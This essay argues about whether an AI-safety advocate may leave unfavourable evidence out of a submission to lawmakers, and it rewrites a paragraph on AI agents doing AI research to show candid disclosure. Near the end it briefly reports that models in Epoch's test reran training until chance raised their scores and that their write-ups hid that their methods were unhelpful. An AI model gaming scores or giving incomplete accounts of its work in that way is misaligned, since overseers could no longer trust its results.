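There is a serious argument that committed partisans can help a field. In models like the one above, scientists stop testing the new treatment once they all believe it is worse. If its first few tests happen to go badly, a group that shares results quickly can abandon it for good, even though it is better. Weatherall and colleagues credit the philosopher Kevin Zollman with showing that groups often do better when they take longer to agree, because some members go on testing the unpopular option. A stubborn partisan could keep that testing going. Fear of extinction from AI was once a fringe concern, and it might have disappeared if nobody had been committed to it.

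Other simulations suggest that partisans who argue in bad faith tend to make groups worse at solving problems. *Micro-bias and macro-performance* (2009) compared trusting agents, well-meaning "conservative" agents who don't fully trust what others tell them, and partisans who neither mean well nor fully trust others. Conservative agents helped the group solve problems when information was very unreliable. Partisans hurt the group's performance, which recovered only when everyone else ignored them completely. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016) found that groups of reliable agents generally succeeded more often than groups of biased ones, though the reliable groups were sometimes slightly slower. Groups that shared no information did worst.

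Zollman's result depends on people who keep testing an unpopular idea, but it gives them no reason to hide the tests that fail. Weatherall and colleagues found that a long disagreement can help scientists reach the truth while giving a propagandist more time to mislead the public. The researcher can therefore keep testing whether AI helps novices make viruses, even if most of her colleagues lose interest after Hong's trial, and still cite the trial whenever she writes about the question.

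A neglected hypothesis needs money, and funders might drop it sooner if its defenders report every disappointing result. None of these simulations includes funders who react that way, so they can't show how many good ideas would lose funding. But if the defenders hide those results, funders can't tell a promising idea from a bad one.

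## What a safety advocate owes the reader, and how to write the submission

Someone can accept that selected evidence misleads readers and distorts a field's literature, and still think the researcher may leave out the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Perhaps she owes the staffer only true sentences, or perhaps the danger from AI is great enough to excuse misleading him. Experiments can't settle this, because it depends on what people owe one another. There are serious arguments that she must always disclose the trial, that her duty to disclose it depends on her role, and that she may omit it when the stakes are high enough.

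### Disclosure as a duty to the reader

The staffer has to form a view on limiting AI models, and he may have to defend it to an MP. If the researcher hides the trial because she fears he might draw the wrong conclusion from it, she makes part of his decision for him without his knowledge, so he can't object. Most people would resent a doctor or a minister who treated them like that, even one who turned out to be right.

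Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, criticises the habit of valuing public trust because it makes people comply. He argues that transparency is first of all an obligation to the public. If he is right, a researcher still owes the public candour even when an experiment suggests that a one-sided message would win more support.

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, propose five principles for scientists reporting uncertain findings: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a clear statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. Some of these matter in themselves, while others are only useful, so scientists can trade them off. Honesty presumably matters in itself. Precision looks more negotiable, so the researcher could round Hong's figures to suit a hurried reader,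 but relevance to the audience wouldn't excuse her for dropping the trial.

In their main example, the IPCC's 2007 assessment gave incomplete projections of sea-level rise because scientists were unsure how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might break up. Some readers may therefore have underestimated the risk. If scientists may leave out whatever complicates their message, the omissions will sometimes weaken the case of people warning of disaster.

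Safety advocates also ask companies to disclose inconvenient evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the overall figure had passed two. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but anyone who thinks the company should still have mentioned its doubts is relying on a rule that also applies to the researcher.

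### Disclosing the role

A campaign group that writes "we want this bill to pass" at the top of its submission hasn't asked anyone to treat the rest as a survey of the science. Legislative staff hear from interest groups all day and expect them to be partial. A strict duty to disclose opposing evidence would also fall mainly on conscientious people. A charity with three employees would use its word limit on the other side's evidence, while a company's lobbyists would present only their own.

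A subtler argument for letting advocates sound like advocates is that readers can recognise a one-sided document, and they would lose that signal if every campaigner learned to write in the balanced tone of a neutral expert. An advocate who concedes two minor points may seem as authoritative as one while still choosing which points to concede. It might be healthier for her to argue hard and say plainly what she wants. The Breakthrough Institute's *America's Honest Brokers* argues that experts should openly state the values that guide a policy decision and stop presenting policy debates as matters of "sound science", because that framing encourages interest groups to distort the evidence.

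Some authors already disclose their position well. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by stating that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* states that its authors are "known for a particular position" on whether AI will soon improve itself, and that this could influence their work.

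But in the five-study example, a staffer who knew the author's role still couldn't tell how far to discount what he read. Readers also tend to trust a researcher's submission more than a campaigner's leaflet. The staffer will take the computer study seriously partly because someone who knows the field chose it, and he would still do so after reading that she wants limits on AI.

Readers have less reason to rely on a volunteer who read about AI and viruses in a newspaper, and she probably doesn't know about the trial, so the duty requires little of her. Her role affects how hard she should search, how much space she gives the other side and how forcefully she argues. It is much harder to see how a role could entitle someone to hide a sound study that she has read and that would change the reader's mind.

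### The case for leaving it out

If strong limits on AI lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, they would save an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today. A duty to be fully open with one committee staffer seems small by comparison.

The staffer may also have only ten minutes to read the submission, and he may take "no significant difference" to mean "no danger". The companies that oppose limits won't cite studies that help her case. If she alone reports evidence on both sides, the documents he reads will favour the companies overall, and he may end up with a less accurate view than if she had left out the unfavourable evidence. On this view, she should care about what he believes after reading everything.

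Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, gives some theoretical support for omission in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, where he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Using climate science as his case, he argues that many people misunderstand how scientists work, so seeing the ordinary mess behind a sound finding can make them reject it. He compares this to showing customers the inside of a sausage factory. *Lying increases trust in science*, a later study, argues similarly that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it. Its author regards this as a problem, and hopes that better science education will stop people expecting scientists to be infallible.

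Moore (2018), replying to John, recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that experts often distrust lay people, just as lay people often distrust experts. The researcher's belief that the staffer would misread the trial is a similar untested prediction. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

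Even if John is right, his argument doesn't help the researcher much. It concerns how people learn from scientific institutions, which check claims before the public hears them. The IPCC may have no duty to publicize disagreements among its authors. But nobody has checked her choice of studies, and a trial result is itself a finding, not part of the messy process that produces one.

A worse problem with the calculation about 800,000 lives is that people who oppose limits can make it too. In its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. Someone who believes such research is the best protection against extinction could conclude that limits make extinction more likely, and leave out every study that supports limits. He and the researcher would have the same stakes in mind but mislead the staffer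 in opposite directions.

Her estimate of the danger also depends partly on the evidence she wants to hide. If the trial is weak, she can explain in a sentence why it shouldn't reassure anybody. If it is strong, it should lower her own estimate of how many lives limits would save, which weakens her excuse for hiding it. She may still be right that he would overreact, and in a particular case leaving the trial out might do more good than harm. But to know that, she would have to know what else he will read, how he will take it, and that nobody else will mention the trial.

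### How much evidence is enough

High stakes do justify changing how much evidence we require for a claim. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that when scientists decide how much evidence is enough, they should consider the consequences of wrongly accepting the claim and of wrongly rejecting it. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined slides of the rats' livers disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the doubtful growths as cancer raises the risk that regulators will restrict a harmless dose and lowers the risk that they will permit a harmful one, and the slides can't show which mistake is worse.

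In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas says that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not stand in for the evidence. A scientist can say that weak evidence is enough because the danger is so great, but she can't call the evidence strong for that reason.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the loss that limits would prevent if it is, and C the loss they would cause if it isn't. Limits are worth having when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p is greater than C ÷ (C + H). If H and C are equal, the government should act when p is above 50%. If H is nine times C, it should act when p is above 10%.

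In the earlier example of five studies, an attentive reader who learned that two had found the risk would put its probability at 14%, which is enough to justify limits for anyone whose threshold is 10%. The researcher could therefore disclose all five studies and still make her case, as long as she argued openly that ignoring a real risk would be a much worse mistake than imposing unnecessary limits. If she showed a trusting staffer only one favourable study, he would believe the risk was 73% likely and would support limits even if he thought the two mistakes equally bad. She would have replaced his judgement of how bad each mistake would be with her own, when elected politicians and their staff are supposed to make that judgement.

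### A rule for the submission

The researcher needs something she can apply in an afternoon, with a limit of about 3,000 words. Her submission should always contain:

1. Her role, her funding, the outcome she wants and her main reason for wanting it, even if that reason is a fear no study has confirmed.
2. The strongest sound evidence she knows against her recommendation. This belongs beside the claim it weakens, in the same kind of figures, with its main limitation close by.
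3. How the comparable studies she knows of divide, if she has room to describe only some. One line will do: "I know of five such studies, and two found the risk."
4. A result that would change her recommendation.

To decide whether to mention a study, an advocate can imagine the staffer first hearing of it from a company's lobbyist. If the staffer could fairly complain that she should have told him, she should include it.

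The advocate can cut almost everything else when space runs out, including methods, background and weak studies on either side. She should choose a rule for what to cut, such as keeping only experiments with a comparison group, before she looks at which way the results point, and apply it to the studies that support her recommendation as well. She doesn't have to search for more contrary evidence, give it equal space or make a company's arguments for it.

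She also shouldn't overwhelm the staffer with doubts. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decisions, argues in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that experts owe decision-makers candid assessments of what they do and don't know. He also warns that experts can be so hesitant that other people's overstated claims displace their knowledge.

Some details could help people do harm. If a trial showed how AI got novices past a difficult step in making a virus, the researcher should leave out the method. She could still report that AI helped them, and say that she had withheld something, why, and whether her conclusion depends on it. A select committee can also agree to take evidence in confidence. The risk of misuse will rarely justify withholding evidence against her own recommendation, because a finding like "AI did no better than the internet"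 is of little use to an attacker.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good model for being open about withheld evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR tells readers that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also gives Anthropic's reason, that the information could speed up other AI developers, and lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know how much they have to take on trust.

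An advocate who says she would change her mind should name a test that somebody is likely to run, a result it might really produce, and what she would then recommend. "I would reconsider if new evidence emerged" commits her to nothing. If no test could change her recommendation, she should tell the staffer, so that he doesn't waste his ten minutes on the studies.

### The evidence on AI that does AI research

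Suppose the researcher's next submission is about AI systems that do AI research. Companies already use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, to write code and run experiments. She fears that agents will eventually build better AI, which will build better AI in turn, faster than people can check the results. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. She wants a law that requires agents to have a person's approval to choose and run large experiments, until outside assessors have checked the company's safeguards.

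She has good evidence that agents are improving. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

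*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models plan experiments and interpret the results. It compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks with clear scores. The models and experts only described experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it reached the same score with less than half the computing time. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

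The same study also contains evidence that points the other way. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and measured only the quality of the final results, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Over a year, the efficiency measure would rise sixteenfold and the quality measure would not quite double, so an advocate could report whichever speed she preferred. None of the 540 solutions they classified contained an element new to the scientific literature. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

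METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

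The strongest evidence against her comes from tests of open-ended research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised chips to develop a new way of training a model. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models did better but had probably seen the human paper in training, and they still didn't fully solve the task. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call its progress "exceptionally fast".

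Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial data, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and mostly answered criticism by adding caveats. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them, but a rerun of one question with another company's model failed in much the same ways.

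Together, the tests suggest that agents do well when a score shows whether they have succeeded, and badly when someone has to judge whether an idea is good.

### One paragraph, written twice

The researcher could write the core of her submission like this:

> AI agents are doing a growing share of AI research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The best model plans experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency is doubling every three months. Anthropic's models are improving at almost twice their historical rate on well-defined tasks, and METR thinks help from AI probably explains most of the increase. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Parliament should require companies to have a human approve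 each large experiment before an agent runs it, until outside assessors have checked the companies' safeguards.

Every sentence is accurate. A staffer who read it would probably think that AI had overtaken human researchers, or was about to. Under the rule, she would write something more like this:

> I work on AI safety and want stricter rules for AI companies. AI agents are doing a growing share of AI research, but they still fail at its most open-ended parts. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though the mix of tasks had changed. On eight tasks with clear scores, the best model planned experiments about 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts (plausible range 1.2 to 4.4). But when Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, one achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method and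 the other achieved none. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open research questions, the agents did all the engineering, but experts rejected both papers. Those were small tests of models that companies have since replaced. I recommend limits now because agents are improving fast, laws take time, and we might not be able to regain control of self-improving AI if we lost it. That fear is my own judgement, and no experiment has confirmed it. Parliament should bar companies from letting agents run large experiments without human approval until outside assessors have checked the companies' safeguards. If the best models of 2028 still achieve less than a third of the human gain on a fresh version of Epoch's test, I would ask only for public reporting.

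Sol scored roughly a third on the generous reading, so a lower score in 2028 would mean that models had not improved at this kind of work in two years. The test has to be new because newer models have probably been trained on the paper behind the old one.

The candid paragraph is about twice as long, and the extra words take up around 4% of a 3,000-word submission. To save space, the researcher kept only results on specific tasks. She therefore left out METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, which would have helped her case. She also left out a judgement that would have hurt it, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

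| What the staffer might ask | After the one-sided paragraph | After the candid paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI already do AI research on its own? | Probably, or very nearly | It does much of the well-defined work, but not the open-ended work |
| Why act now? | Because it is already happening | Because agents are improving fast and a loss of control might be permanent |
| What will a company say in reply? | He can't tell | That agents fail at open-ended research, which he already knows |
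| What would show that the author is wrong? | He can't tell | A poor score on a new version of Epoch's test in 2028 |

The candid version may win less support from a staffer who only wants a striking figure for a speech. But the researcher can also find arguments for her policy in the evidence she was tempted to drop. Both models in Epoch's test reran nearly identical training runs until chance improved their scores. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. That is a good reason to have a person check the work. If she makes this argument, she should also report that Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar cheating and found no significant amount. Their agents started with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the results didn't support them.

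Her evidence about the agents' failures is also relevant to what limits would cost. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If that is generally true, a law requiring human approval for large experiments would cost companies little today, so C in the calculation above is small. She can't easily argue this after the one-sided paragraph, which suggests that agents are already taking over. The staffer might still decide that a law can wait until Epoch has repeated its test, and though she would disagree, she couldn't say he had misread the evidence.
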